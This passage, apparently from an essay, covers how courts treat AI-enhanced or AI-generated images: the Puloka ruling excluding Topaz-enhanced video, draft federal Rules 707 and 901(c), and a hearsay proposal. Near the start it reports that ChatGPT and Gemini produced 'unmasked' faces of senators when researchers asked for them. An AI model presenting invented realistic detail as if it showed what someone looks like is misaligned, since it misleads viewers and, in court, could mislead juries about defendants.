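The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses that distinction. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not fiction or role-play that a user has set up. Under these rules, Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has, and it must not create false impressions through false statements or misleading implication. The last rule would cover a realistic invented jaw even if a picture is not an assertion, because showing the jaw implies that somebody knows what it looks like.

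Principles this broad don't guarantee any particular behaviour. ChatGPT and Gemini both unmasked senators when Cooper and Farid asked them to. To show that its honesty rules apply to pictures, a developer could publish how often its system draws, asks or declines in response to the paired requests in the first test.

### AI-enhanced images in court

Courts have a stronger reason than chatbot companies to ask whether a picture adds information that its source lacks, because a jury may act on it. The leading US ruling involves about ten seconds of phone video. Washington State prosecutors charged a man, Puloka, with shooting dead three people at a sports bar in Des Moines, near Seattle. He said he had tried to calm the situation and fired in self-defence. A bystander's video was blurry, and the defence wanted to show the jury a sharper version. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*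 reported that the defence's expert, a videographer with no forensic training, had used AI on seven videos in all.

He had run the footage through Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that sharpens and enlarges video. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on, and agreed that its algorithm was opaque. The prosecution's expert, Grant Fredericks, was a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, Fredericks told the court that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16. He also said that objects in the result had not kept their original shapes and colours.

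Any method that makes a frame sixteen times larger has to supply about fifteen of every sixteen pixels, so the number of new pixels is a weaker objection than it sounds. The source of their values matters more. The simplest accepted method, *nearest neighbour*, copies the closest recorded pixel, and others calculate a weighted average of several nearby ones. Any analyst can repeat the calculation and get the same picture. Topaz instead filled in detail using patterns from other people's videos.

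On March 29, 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts use the *Frye* test, under which a novel scientific technique must have general acceptance among the relevant experts. The judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that the analysts did not accept the technique. The judge also found it unreliable and feared a time-consuming trial within the trial about software that nobody could explain. The judge described the enhanced video as a representation of "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Jurors saw the original footage and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole.

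A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article in the January 2026 issue of a criminal law magazine, knew of no published US decision approving such video. The court's reasoning also leaves room for better tools. If a developer measured a program's errors on footage like the evidence and independent analysts reproduced the results, the analysts might come to accept the program.

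In US courts, calling a picture an illustration does not remove the duty to show that it is accurate. Resch explains that a lawyer might call an enhanced video a duplicate, because the rules generally let a party use a duplicate in place of an original recording. Resch advises opponents to answer that a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original, and that generated detail makes the video a reconstruction. If the lawyer then calls the video only a visual aid, it still has to represent fairly and accurately what it purports to show.

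### The proposed federal rule

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be reliable. The rule clearly applies to an expert who relies on AI, but less clearly to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The judicial committee in charge of the rules proposed Rule 707 to close that gap and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026.

Many commentators thought the proposal's term for the evidence it covered, "machine-generated", was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others answered that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence, but decided in May not to advance it for the time being. Under the revised draft, AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human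 witness must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party offering it would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain the system, and would have to give the other side notice.

In its draft notes, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. If a prosecutor offered an unmasked face as a likeness of the defendant, the image would probably fail these tests, because Cooper and Farid's unmasked senators often failed to match their own portraits. The committee also suggests telling jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

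The rule's short-term prospects are poor. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 15, 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version would need more than three years to take effect.

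The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. A party who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Only fifteen federal judges reported in a survey that they had dealt with such issues. The rule concerns where an item came from. A prosecutor who openly presented a DNA portrait as a computer's prediction would not be passing off a fake, so the reliability rules would govern how far to trust the portrait.

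Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises. He would extend the rule against *hearsay*, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI, with its usual exceptions. The rule applies when a police officer testifies that a neighbour identified the defendant as the culprit, but no rule squarely prevents the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

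Courts that adopted Bellin's proposal would need to treat a picture given in answer to a question as a statement. Otherwise, a party could avoid the rule by asking for a drawing. If an officer may not testify that a chatbot named the defendant, it would be strange to let him show the jury a face that the chatbot drew when he asked what the culprit looked like.

Rules about trials address only part of the problem. Resch argues in *Digital Parallel Construction* that the most dangerous AI evidence may be a processing step the prosecutor never mentions. An officer could sharpen a blurry face with AI, search a database with the result, find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence. The jury would see only the original video. The notice requirement in draft Rule 707 covers only evidence a party intends to offer at trial, so a state rule with the same wording would not have required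 prosecutors to tell Chanel Lewis's lawyers about the DNA prediction made before his arrest.
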